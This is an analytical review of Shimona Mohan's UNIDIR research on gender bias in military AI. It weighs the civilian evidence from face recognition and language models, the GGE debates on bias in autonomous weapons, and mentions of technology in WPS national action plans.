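# Shimona Mohan's UNIDIR research on gender bias in security and military AI

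## Mohan's work and the UNIDIR research it builds on

Shimona Mohan is a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded institute in Geneva. She studies how gender and other social biases enter the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that armed forces and security agencies use. *Filling the Blanks* (Mohan, 2023) gives the fullest account of her central claim that AI systems are not neutral. They can take in bias through their data, their algorithms or the people who build and run them, and then repeat it in their results. Researchers have found such bias in civilian products. Mohan expects it in military ones too, because armed forces and the software industry both employ far more men than women, and because weapons reviews and diplomatic texts seldom deal with gender. A recognition system might then mistake a woman for an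 object, or a civilian man for a combatant. Mohan infers the military part of her claim from civilian cases and does not test military software herself.

Mohan first worked at UNIDIR around 2021, in a junior post as a graduate professional. Her Youth4Disarmament profile, *Shimona Mohan*, lists a UNIDIR paper from December 2021, written with Renata Hessmann Dalaqua and Hana Salama, on how South and South-East Asian participants saw gender in arms control. By August 2022 she was publishing with the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. By March 2024 she was back in Geneva, addressing diplomats on UNIDIR's behalf in *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (Mohan, 2024). Her UNIDIR staff page, *Shimona Mohan*, lists her in both the Integrated Approaches programme and the Security and Technology programme.

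Mohan's main texts are mostly short. She wrote the issue brief *Filling the Blanks* (August 2023) alone. She wrote a factsheet, *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, with Dongyoun Cho, which UNIDIR published in 2024, and a second one alone, *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda* (Mohan, 2025). With five others, she wrote a policy road map, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace and Security* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), which covers bias as one difficulty among many. With four others, she wrote *Mainstreaming Gender in Cybersecurity* (Pytlak, Steinbrecher and colleagues, 2026), a compendium of good practices that UNIDIR produced with the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

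The 2023 brief is the fullest statement of Mohan's argument, but UNIDIR did not publish it. She wrote it as a research assistant at the Observer Research Foundation, between her two periods in Geneva. The 2024 factsheet links to the brief, which gives the reasoning that the factsheet's one-line statements leave out.

### The basic concepts

In this research, gender bias means privileging one gender over others. The definition comes from Chandler (2021), *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, which distinguishes it from statistical bias, a systematic difference between a sample and the population it represents. A system without statistical bias can still show gender bias. For example, if an army trains a recruitment tool on a complete and accurate record of everyone it has ever enlisted, the sample matches the population exactly. But if the army enlisted few women, the tool may learn to pass over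 qualified women. Gender bias can also harm men, since a model that has learned to associate men with fighting may fail to recognise male civilians as civilians.

Military AI, again following Chandler, means any AI built for national security. It includes AI for personnel management, logistics, intelligence, cyber operations and command as well as weapons, so many military AI systems never select a target. States disagree about what counts as military. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that some governments include policing, border control and disaster relief, while others include only battlefield uses.

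Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are a much narrower class. States have not agreed on a definition. Mohan and Cho use the broad understanding of LAWS as weapons whose design allows them, once active, to select and engage targets without human intervention. States discuss LAWS in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

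Mohan ties her proposals to two older frameworks, the Women, Peace and Security (WPS) agenda and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The WPS agenda consists of UN Security Council resolution 1325, from 2000, and the resolutions that followed it. As Mohan explains in the 2025 factsheet, it has four pillars: women's participation in peace and security work, the protection of women and girls, the prevention of violence against them, and relief and recovery that meet their needs. States carry it out through published national action plans. Article 36 requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it. A gender review would also examine how the system represents people of different genders and how it affects them.

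### Bias, representation and cybersecurity, 2018 to 2021

UNIDIR wrote about bias in weapons before it wrote about gender in AI. Its 2018 primer for non-technical readers, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, grew out of a meeting in New York the previous October. The primer uses "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard, so an algorithm can meet one standard while deviating from another. For example, if race helps to predict default in a bank's historical data, the developer has to choose between an algorithm that uses race and may break the law, and one that ignores race and departs from the statistical pattern.

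The primer names three technical sources of bias: training data that do not match the conditions of use, information the algorithm should not use, and processing that itself skews the result. Users can add to these by deploying a system outside its intended setting or misreading its output. In one hypothetical example, a weapon is designed to fire on any ship that crosses a boundary, but its commander believes it distinguishes hostile ships from friendly ones. The algorithm works exactly as its designers intended, but the weapon fires on friendly ships that cross the boundary and not on hostile ships just outside it.

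The primer mentions gender only in passing, mainly in examples about hiring. In one, it cautions that if a warehouse hires more men than women, the gap alone does not prove that its hiring algorithm is unfair, because the algorithm may measure something the job requires, such as the ability to lift 40 kilograms. Mohan's brief does not address this caution. The primer also treats some bias as unavoidable and some as useful, as when a developer deliberately skews an algorithm to offset poor data. Mohan and Cho, by contrast, trace bias to "oversights", a word that suggests an avoidable mistake.

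In separate UNIDIR research, *Still Behind the Curve*, Dalaqua, Egeland and Hugo (2019) measured women's share of the diplomats in arms control and disarmament forums, and held focus groups to learn how diplomats themselves saw the pattern. According to Dalaqua's summary slides on GlobalNET, women made up only a third of accredited diplomats and, on average, a fifth in the smaller, more specialised forums. Men led about 80 per cent of delegations. Mohan and Cho also give the share of women as one third, and mention the GGE as an example of such a forum. These figures are good evidence of who takes part in the talks, but they don't show whether delegations with more women would write different rules for autonomous weapons, and they are irrelevant to how often a weapon errs.

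Two UNIDIR reports from 2021 brought gender into research on digital technology. *Gender approaches to cybersecurity* (Millar, Shires and Tropina, 2021) drew on existing research and interviews to examine who influences policy and company decisions, who has access to resources such as privacy protection, and what people assume about the victims and perpetrators of online violence. *System Update*, by Lisa Sharland and colleagues, proposed linking cybersecurity to the WPS agenda. Mohan cites it in her 2023 brief when she recommends gendered threat modelling, a check for dangers that designers may have missed because they mainly affect one gender.

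### Chandler's report of 2021

The work closest to Mohan's own is *Does Military AI Have Gender?* Katherine Chandler, who studies technology, media and gender at Georgetown University, wrote the report and thanks Mohan, among others, for comments. When Mohan listed UNIDIR's activities on the subject for diplomats in March 2024, it was the only report she named under research. Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) announced the project while it was still in progress. The project aimed to uncover the gendered assumptions in machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in large sets of examples, and to identify ways to reduce the harm.

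Chandler reviewed about ten years of research on gender and machine learning, nearly all of it on civilian systems, and applied the findings to military uses. She did not test a military system. Her guiding questions were who builds the technology, for whom, and with whose interests in mind.

She then adds three case studies. The first is ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that computer scientists used to train image-recognition tools. After a 2019 review found offensive labels among its pictures of people, its managers removed more than 600,000 images. Tools trained on the collection labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride and a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art.

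The second case concerns telling civilians from combatants. Chandler describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks to attack red balloons, which stood for enemy fighters, and to leave balloons of other colours alone. Some cadets programmed their tanks to turn away from the "civilians", and others let their tanks burst balloons freely. She objects that real combatants do not come in one colour, and asks what a system would learn about men if its training data came from the war in Afghanistan.

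Her third case is an armed drone that may have attacked retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. Outsiders don't know whether a human operator controlled it or what model it used, and the promotional video that Chandler examined shows it exploding in front of a square target. The case illustrates secrecy and limited testing but offers no evidence about gender. Only the ImageNet case documents bias in a working AI system, and that system is civilian.

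Chandler argues that no neutral "human" exists for a system to model. Machine learning has to reduce people to categories and data points. Someone chooses the categories and the examples, and the people in the examples come to stand for everyone. Because the default person in much existing data is a man, a system that appears to ignore gender treats men as the norm in practice. Deleting gender from the data does not solve the problem, because other features, such as uniforms or signs of a weapon, can still indicate a person's gender.

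The civilian research provides good evidence that systems trained on unrepresentative examples often work worse for the people those examples leave out. The broader thesis, that every model of a human being favours some kind of person, is a philosophical position that error rates cannot settle. Chandler also sees a problem that better data would not solve, which is that a targeting system may help to kill the people it must represent accurately. More accurate recognition could protect a civilian, but it could equally make surveillance more effective.

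Chandler recommends a gender-based review of military AI. Developers would document where their data came from and what uses they recommend. Independent testers would measure performance by gender, age and race, and by combinations of the three, in scenarios that differ from the training data. Their team would include specialists in gender studies and take comments from the system's future users. The review would cover personnel and logistics software as well as weapons, and the safe disposal of data at the end of a system's life. For some software that identifies people, she also wants an international committee of experts to look for assumptions that hold only in one culture.

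In addition to review, Chandler calls for moratoriums or bans on applications that could continue or worsen gender-based harm. She endorses the limits on autonomous weapons that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General had already called for, but points out that a ban on such weapons would not cover any other military use. Her own test is very broad, because almost any system that learns from past data could continue an existing inequality, and she neither sets a threshold of harm nor explains who would apply one. The call appears in the report's executive summary, whereas the two recommendations at the end of the report concern WPS policy and assessment. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Chandler (2022) words the test differently, asking for moratoriums on systems that fail to account adequately for the diversity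 of the world's people. She also concedes there that her report does not adequately cover children, non-binary people and people with disabilities.

### What Mohan keeps, shortens and leaves out

In the 2024 factsheet, Mohan and Cho repeat, almost word for word, Chandler's thesis that there is no neutral category of "human" and that military systems should therefore be transparent about how they respond to human diversity. They also acknowledge, as Chandler does, that evidence of bias is easy to find in civilian AI but scarcer for military AI. In the 2023 brief, Mohan cites Chandler on the danger that targeting software poses to civilian men. She covers law and diplomacy more fully, and discusses the gaps in technology, weapons reviews and international policy separately.

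The factsheet reduces the gender-based review to a single recommendation, that states conduct gender reviews within their regular legal reviews of weapons. Chandler wanted independent testing of all military AI, but a legal review covers only weapons, and the armed forces or an allied research agency conduct it. Mohan herself complains in the brief that these reviews have no outside check. The 2018 primer had already warned that Article 36 reviews may not capture what an assessor needs to know about the origin of bias, such as the source of the training data.

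The brief and the 2024 factsheet both omit Chandler's worry that better representation may also mean better targeting. They also omit her call for moratoriums or bans, as does the 2025 factsheet. In the brief, Mohan credits the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a prohibition, with helping to keep gender on the agenda, but she does not adopt its demand. She asks states to correct and check their systems, but never to give one up. She does not explain the omission. Institutional caution at UNIDIR is an unlikely reason, since UNIDIR published Chandler's call and Mohan wrote her brief elsewhere.

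## How bias could enter a military system, and the civilian evidence

### Three sources of bias

Mohan names three sources of bias: the data, the model, and the people who build and run the system. She treats the data and the model as direct causes and the people as more of a catalyst, because their assumptions, or their failure to notice a problem, let the bias reach the output.

A system whose training set contains few women, or shows them in only a few roles, will probably make more mistakes about them. Representative data are rare, partly because few governments pay for them. Mohan cites a 2018 estimate by UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, that only 13 per cent of countries had a dedicated budget for gender statistics. Developers collect much of their data from the internet, but Chandler notes that about 40 per cent of the world's population had no access to it in 2021, and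 that most of those people were women and girls. More than half the pictures in the image dataset ImageNet came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than 3 per cent from China and India. Armed forces have the same problem. In 2020 Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the data behind current systems did not represent the world's terrain or its faces.

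Studies conflict on how far unbalanced data explain errors in face recognition, and researchers disagree about how much better data would help, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Men made up 77.5 per cent of the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection, because its makers drew on news photographs. A later collection, BUPT-Balancedface, included equal numbers of pictures from four racial groups, but the faces in two of the groups consistently appeared larger than those in the other two.

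Bias can also come from the way a model learns. In supervised learning, people label each training example and the model learns to reproduce the labels. If annotators keep labelling nurses as women and doctors as men, and nobody corrects them, the model will do the same with new pictures. Mohan adds that developers often can't see how a model reached its output, so they find the bias only after it has produced bad results. A model can also exaggerate the patterns it learns. Chandler cites one, trained on Google News articles, that exaggerated the link between "computer scientist" and "man". She also cites an American program that overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Later research found that the program relied on proxies, indirect measures whose meaning differed between groups.

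Mohan's own example of a biased model is less well supported. She calls Apple's credit card algorithm sexist because it gave men more credit than women with similar or better credit histories. Judging by its headline, the *New York Times* article she cites reported complaints and an investigation, not a finding of bias.

The evidence about people comes mainly from policing. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face match. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Officers could have corrected the software's bad match but did not. Human review is often a weak safeguard. Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports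 in the talk *Face Recognition* that algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces. Their advantage is greatest when the person is tired, rushed, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar population, and all of these conditions could apply at once to a soldier on an operation abroad.

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) describe much the same mechanisms but divide them differently. They treat bias in society as the ultimate source. They also treat bias that arises in use as a separate category, for example when forces take a threat-detection tool trained on rural areas into a city. Mohan does not list a change of setting separately, although her argument about civilian software in war depends on one.

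### The "gender vacuum"

Mohan thinks military AI is especially prone to these faults because its makers conceive it in a "gender vacuum", in which neither developers nor policymakers give gender serious attention. She argues that armed forces have long equated soldiers with men. To show how few women work in software or the military, she puts men at about 92 per cent of software professionals, and women at between 0.3 and 20 per cent of armed forces, depending on the country. Both figures come from Statista, a commercial statistics site.

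The 92 per cent figure is for software developers in 2022. Women's share is higher in groups closer to AI, though they are still a minority. Chandler reports that women make up 24 per cent of computer scientists and, in 2019, made up 25 per cent of employees in the US defence industry. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) cites an International Labour Organization figure of 30 per cent for the AI workforce. Mohan's premise therefore holds, though the imbalance is smaller than her number suggests.

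It is harder to show that a male workforce makes software worse for women, though some evidence on race supports the idea. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western face recognition algorithms did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did the reverse. Where the developers worked evidently made a difference, but the result does not show how much was due to their own blind spots and how much to the images available to them. A team with more women could still train its model on images mostly of men.

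### The two targeting errors

Software could class civilian men as combatants even when it works as intended. Mohan points out that a force could deliberately use face recognition to single out men and boys because it presumes that men fight. Armed forces have made the same presumption without AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite earlier research on targeting decisions that treated men of a certain age, in a certain place, as lawful targets.

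Chandler uses the war in Afghanistan to explain how software could learn the presumption. She writes that gender and age were deciding factors in whether a person there was an acceptable target. Records of those decisions would probably label men of military age as potential targets, and women and children as non-combatants. A classifier trained on these records would learn to treat men of military age, including civilians, as potential targets. It would thus turn a judgement that soldiers made in particular circumstances into a general rule. It might also rely on dress and head coverings, which vary by region.

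Ordinary testing could miss the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the records mark 1,000 men as targets and 300 of them were civilians. A classifier that reproduces every label would score 100 per cent against the records while being wrong about 300 men. More records of the same kind would not help, because the labels record the soldiers' opinions of the men, not their actual status. The same classifier would tend to overlook women who fight. Chandler's example explains how this bias could arise, but she does not identify a real dataset that contains it.

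Mohan reasons that because face recognition already has trouble identifying women, a military system might mistake a civilian woman for an object and attack her. But a weapon that fires at people would be less likely to fire at a woman it had failed to detect. The danger is greater when software is used to find people so that they can be spared. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a tool for estimating civilian harm before an attack may fail to account for people in wheelchairs if its data contain none. A tool that missed women would likewise underestimate civilian harm.

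### The review of 133 systems

Chandler and Mohan both cite a 2021 review to show that gender bias is common in civilian AI. The review found gender bias in 59 of 133 AI systems (44 per cent) and both gender and racial bias in 34 (26 per cent). Chandler and Mohan describe the 133 as "biased AI systems", but Mohan and Cho leave out the word "biased" in the 2024 UNIDIR factsheet, so a reader would naturally conclude that almost half of all AI systems have a gender bias.

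The review cannot support that conclusion. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi wrote it and published the figures in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which is probably why Mohan calls it a Stanford study. They worked at the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership, at the University of California, Berkeley, where they kept a public list called *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. The list collects documented examples of bias, and readers are invited to send in more. A system therefore appears on it only after someone has reported it as biased.

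The 44 per cent is the share of known cases of bias that involve gender. To estimate how common gender bias is, a researcher would need a sample of all AI systems, including those that treat men and women alike. The list would be the same whether the 59 systems came from 200 in use, a rate of about 30 per cent, or from 20,000, a rate of about 0.3 per cent. It could also omit many biased systems, because people don't report biases they haven't looked for.

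Like Mohan and Cho, UN Women leaves out the word when citing the figure, both in *Artificial intelligence and gender equality*, from 2024, and in an article that the Global Government Forum summarised in July 2026. Both credit Berkeley correctly. The cases date from 1988 to 2021, so they are also weak evidence about current systems. The list does show that gender bias has occurred in many civilian products and industries. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Smith and Rustagi report that 70 per cent of the gender-biased systems gave women and non-binary people a poorer service, while about 19 per cent endangered someone's physical safety.

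### Gender Shades and later tests of face software

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The programs mislabelled fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men and up to about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women.

Mohan writes that most such software does not "recognise" darker female faces up to 34 per cent of the time, and the UNIDIR factsheet says that popular technologies "do not detect" certain faces. However, the study measured how often software misclassified gender. A program that labels a woman as a man has still detected a human face, so the result is not evidence that a weapon would mistake her for an object. It is more relevant to the other targeting error. If a force treated men of military age as suspects, its software would have to judge gender and age, and a woman it labelled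 as a man could become a suspect too.

The programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested are now old. A 2021 evaluation that Chandler cites still found more errors for dark-skinned women, though at lower rates. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and the gaps between groups were both falling among the newest algorithms for estimating age from a face.

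Face recognition in the strict sense is the different task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The software gives each pair a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative misses a true match. For NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, testers set each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false positive overall. They then calculate the false positive rate separately by sex, age group and region of birth.

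The Federation of American Scientists reports that, in NIST's figures from March 2025, the ten best face recognition systems had on average about 4.6 times as many false positives for women as for men. False negatives varied much less between groups. With good pictures, both false positive rates are tiny, so the gap between men and women may matter little. The gap is more serious for some groups. The best system's false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Ratios between such narrow groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that racial gaps in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. Some developers have narrowed their gaps since 2018, while others' gaps have widened.

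Face recognition makes more errors when pictures are poor. Grother shows that false matches increase when a face is turned away from the camera or the resolution is very low. In a comparison by the Federation of American Scientists, the best system missed about 1 in 500 matches on police mugshots and about 1 in 30 on pictures from a kiosk. Surveillance pictures are harder still, and researchers cannot reliably measure the gap between women and men on them because they have no large collection that records each person's identity and demographic group. Some evidence suggests that gaps between groups grow as the task gets harder.

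Even a reliable ratio would not apply directly to a list of wanted fighters. False positives occur mainly because two faces look alike, and NIST notes that the effect grows when the affected group appears both in the stored pictures and among the people the system checks. If a watch list contained almost no women, the software would have few female faces to confuse with a passing woman's. It might then produce more false matches for men, even though the same algorithm made more errors on women in NIST's tests.

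### Language models

Language models are relevant to the personnel and intelligence uses of military AI. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes an experiment with three of them. The researchers used more than 550 job descriptions and 550 résumés, and gave each résumé 80 different names associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. The models scored how well each résumé suited each job, and the researchers found significant discrimination by gender and race. Because they changed only the name, they could attribute the difference to it, which isn't possible with a list of reported cases.

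When UNESCO asked language models to complete sentences that began with a person's gender, about 20 per cent of the responses were sexist or misogynistic, according to the Global Government Forum. Both tests predate the models in use in late 2026, so their exact rates are out of date.

An army that tested its own recruitment software would also have to decide what counts as fair. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, Rozado (2026) distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness. Individual fairness means treating everyone alike regardless of gender, while group fairness may require treating people differently to correct for unequal circumstances. A tool that ignored names would meet the individual standard but might still fail the group standard, because other details can indicate gender.

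### What carries over to military systems

Mohan argues that civilian tools such as face recognition can move "seamlessly" into war, and cites a Reuters report from March 2022 that Ukraine had begun to use face recognition from Clearview AI, an American company. But such tools may not work as well in war. Chandler describes a test in which image-recognition accuracy fell from 97 per cent to between 50 and 55 per cent when researchers used pictures of objects lying on their sides, shot from odd angles or surrounded by clutter. The result is a good reason to expect more errors in war, but it does not show whether women or men would suffer more of them.

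Clearview's software also provides the nearest thing to a public test of a system used in war. Grother presents results for a Clearview algorithm from February 2024, which searched for people in photographs from air border crossings. When ten years had passed since a first photograph taken in a person's early teens, the algorithm missed 22.3 per cent of males and 15.5 per cent of females, but at older ages it found men more easily than women. The algorithm was newer than anything Ukraine had in 2022, and it was tested on airport photographs rather than images from a war.

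No armed force appears to have published the error rates of a military system separately for women and men. Chandler, Mohan, and Blanchard and Bruun cite no such figures. They also cite no test of whether software that detects people misses women more often than men, which is the measurement most needed to assess Mohan's fear about women. A simple test would be to show the detector equal numbers of men and women at the same distance, in the same light and posture, and count how many of each it misses. Blanchard and Bruun call the humanitarian consequences of bias in military AI "relatively underexplored".

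How far the civilian evidence applies to military systems depends on how closely the tasks match. An army that buys a tool to screen applications uses it for the same job as a civilian employer, and should expect similar faults until its own tests show otherwise. The same applies to voice control. Chandler imagines a cockpit system that does not recognise a woman pilot's voice, and cites a 2016 study in which a speech program was 70 per cent more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's. That result is old enough that the test should be repeated before anyone assumes the gap has closed.

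Civilian tests give reason to expect that face recognition against a watch list would have unequal error rates for men and women, but they do not show how large the gap would be or which sex would fare worse. They include no task equivalent to deciding who is a combatant, so they provide no error rate for a weapon that does this. The argument that such a weapon could be biased rests on Chandler's account of how a classifier could learn from past targeting, and on the record of forces presuming that men of a certain age are fighters. Both make the misclassification of civilian men the better supported of Mohan's two fears.

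## What reviews of state documents and expert workshops found

Mohan and her colleagues have gathered some of their own evidence on how governments and practitioners deal with gender. They reviewed the records of the GGE, counted mentions of technology in WPS action plans, and held workshops on cybersecurity. This work helps show how far states have taken up the subject, but it provides little evidence on whether any system is biased.

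### Gender in the GGE, 2017 to 2024

*What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence* (Cho, 2024), a set of slides for diplomats, outlines how UNIDIR's researchers reviewed the GGE talks since 2016. They looked for arguments about gender, examined what women contributed to the debate, and counted references to gender, women and bias. Neither the slides nor the factsheet that Mohan and Cho published the same month includes the word counts.

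Mohan and Cho's UNIDIR factsheet traces how delegates discussed gender in talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In 2017 and 2018, delegates talked about including gender perspectives and balancing their delegations. From 2019, they discussed gender and racial bias in datasets and algorithms as an ethical problem and a threat to the weapons' performance. From 2021, they treated gender bias as part of risk mitigation, one of 11 guiding principles on LAWS that every party to the CCW had accepted. Gender bias stayed on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but does not appear in the final documents from those years.

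The omission is weak evidence of what most states thought, because the GGE works by consensus and a single delegation can keep a phrase out of a report. Mohan and Cho do not explain why gender was dropped or name any state that opposed including it.

In March 2024 a group of states submitted a working paper, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*. Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, written a week after the session, lists six states: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. Cho, in slides from August, gives the number as ten. Four more states may have added their names in between, but neither Bode nor Cho says so.

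Bode, who studies war at the University of Southern Denmark, calls the March debate the GGE's most substantive discussion of bias up to then. She argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical fixes alone will not solve it. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), a study of transcripts from the 2024 sessions, found deadlocks over how to put rules on bias into practice. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots funded the project.

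### Which biases to name

Delegates have also disagreed about whether to name gender. A draft of the 2023 report referred in passing to "unintended bias". The Philippine delegate asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias, because biased algorithms would affect people of colour, minorities and other vulnerable groups. Canada wanted the text to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama made the same point.

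The alternative is an umbrella term such as "social biases", which the organisers of the March 2024 event that Mohan addressed used in their announcement. They listed gender as one of these biases, along with age, ethnicity and disability. A broad term helps because looking at gender alone can hide part of a problem. *Gender Shades* found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, and a test that compared only women with men would have hidden much of that disparity.

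But a broad term is also easier to satisfy without addressing gender. A ministry could check whether a sensor works as well in snow as in sand and report that it had dealt with unintended bias, without ever comparing the results for women and men. Canada's list would prevent this without singling out gender.

Pytlak and colleagues report from their cybersecurity workshops that people in multilateral settings sometimes see work on gender as a Western initiative, which is one possible reason some governments might resist the word "gender". That description doesn't fit the GGE very well, since the Philippines, Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama were among the states asking for more specific language.

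### The draft rules of 2025 and 2026

From 2024 the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the group had until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. They single out how to characterise LAWS and how to describe the human control such weapons require, but not bias, as subjects that took up much of the debate in 2025.

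The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) briefly covers bias. It says states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", including bias in datasets. A separate point covers automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too readily on a machine's output. The draft does not mention gender, race, age or disability. It also does not require states to report test results for separate groups, so other governments would have no way to check whether the measures had worked.

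Two other provisions could matter more to the people Mohan worries about. One calls for testing that includes realistic simulations of operational conditions, which might expose errors that tests on clean pictures miss. The other would restrict LAWS to "military objects". A weapon under that restriction would not need to distinguish civilian men from fighters, which would largely remove the better supported of Mohan's two fears. Her other fear would remain, because the weapon could still mistake a woman for a military object and attack her.

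Campaigners wanted different things from the bias clause. Stop Killer Robots preferred the term "algorithmic bias" and warned that states can reduce bias but not eliminate it. The campaign sees this as a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to keep the draft's existing references to bias.

Support for opening negotiations grew during the last year of the mandate. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text at the start of the March session and more than 70 by the end of the week.

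On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft of the final report. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he went through the main changes without mentioning bias. Armenia's delegate welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias that the draft had kept, and hoped they would remain. Canada had co-sponsored the 2024 working paper, but its delegate did not ask for stronger language on bias, saying that Canada, like others, could think of amendments but would accept the text as it stood. The chair had by then asked everyone to raise only a few points, so Canada's restraint does not mean it had lost interest.

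The group adopted its report the next day, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a United Nations transcript, the chair said the report had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, where states agreed to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, so the CCW still has no binding rule on bias in autonomous weapons.

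### Technology in WPS action plans

Mohan's 2025 factsheet reports that by December 2024, more than 110 countries had adopted nearly 200 national action plans and 14 regional ones on women, peace and security (WPS). Only 15 of the national plans, or about 7.5 per cent, refer to technologies such as cybersecurity and AI. Four regional plans also refer to them: those of the Southern African Development Community (2018–22), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (2022), NATO (2024) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (2025).

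Even these figures overstate the attention to AI. The passages that UNIDIR found are mostly about online abuse, women's poorer access to digital technology, and gender equality in cybersecurity. AI appears in "just a few" of the plans, and Mohan does not give a separate number for it. In those plans, governments warn of bias in machine learning or promise to correct it so that people can trust the systems.

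The total of nearly 200, on the other hand, makes governments look less attentive than they are, because it includes old plans that later versions have replaced. A government writing in 2008 had little reason to mention machine learning. If, for illustration, 110 countries each had one plan in force and all 15 references were in those plans, the share would be about 14 per cent, nearly double the figure based on the full total. The regional count has a similar but smaller problem, because the total of 14 is for December 2024 but one of the four plans that mention technology dates from 2025.

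Mohan also does not say how UNIDIR searched the plans, including which terms it used or how it handled different languages. A government that leaves AI out of its WPS plan may cover it in a defence strategy instead. The count supports the modest conclusion that these plans had rarely mentioned AI by 2025. To find out whether governments are now starting to include AI more often, a researcher would need to look only at plans from the past few years and count AI separately from cybersecurity.

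### AI as an opportunity and an obstacle

The 2024 factsheet on weapons covers only the risks of AI. In the 2025 factsheet, Mohan also lists ways AI could serve the WPS agenda, alongside the obstacles.

Mohan suggests that forecasting systems could help prevent violence by detecting rising tensions early enough for someone to act. But early warning systems have been misleading in the past, and an AI tool with little context can misread a complicated political situation. For protection, software that analyses satellite images could speed up the search for violations of humanitarian law and for violence against women and girls.

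In relief and recovery, drones could carry medical aid and supplies for women to hard-to-reach places. AI could also support education after a conflict. But if aid agencies rely on systems whose data do not distinguish between groups, they may leave some people out when identifying those in need and distributing aid. Mohan adds that medical algorithms have denied people appropriate care because of their gender, race or age.

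The longest list of benefits and risks concerns women's participation. AI tools in local languages could help women's groups reach more people, simulations could help mediators prepare, and training in AI could bring more women into security work. But women have less access to digital technology than men, deepfakes and other online attacks drive women activists out of public life, and some recruitment software has passed over women candidates.

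Most of the listed opportunities are things AI could do, while several of the listed obstacles have already happened, mainly in civilian life. Mohan does not estimate how many women either would affect. A government considering a forecasting system, for example, would want to know how often it raised false alarms, how many conflicts it missed, and whether it was worse at predicting violence against women than other violence. Without such figures, comparing the lists can't show whether AI would do the agenda more good than harm.

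### The cybersecurity workshops

For the 2026 compendium on gender in cybersecurity, which Mohan co-authored, UNIDIR and the Stimson Center held five online workshops in September and October 2025. The 89 practitioners who took part came from all five of the UN's regional groups. Speakers from the governments of Canada, Chile, Malawi and the Netherlands, among others, opened the discussions. The organisers also surveyed practitioners, receiving 11 replies, and reviewed existing research. They then identified recurring themes.

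The workshops were a reasonable way to collect ideas but a poor way to measure opinion. The organisers invited people who already worked on these subjects, so agreement among them does not show that governments agree. The workshops were also confidential, and the authors seldom name who held a view or say how many did, so readers often cannot tell one participant's remark from a view that most of them shared.

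Pytlak and colleagues write that during national elections in 2024, people used AI-generated deepfakes and networks of automated accounts to discourage women from taking part in politics. Participants also discussed software that discriminates without anyone intending it, such as hiring tools that favour men and credit models that penalise women for career breaks, which have little to do with whether they repay loans.

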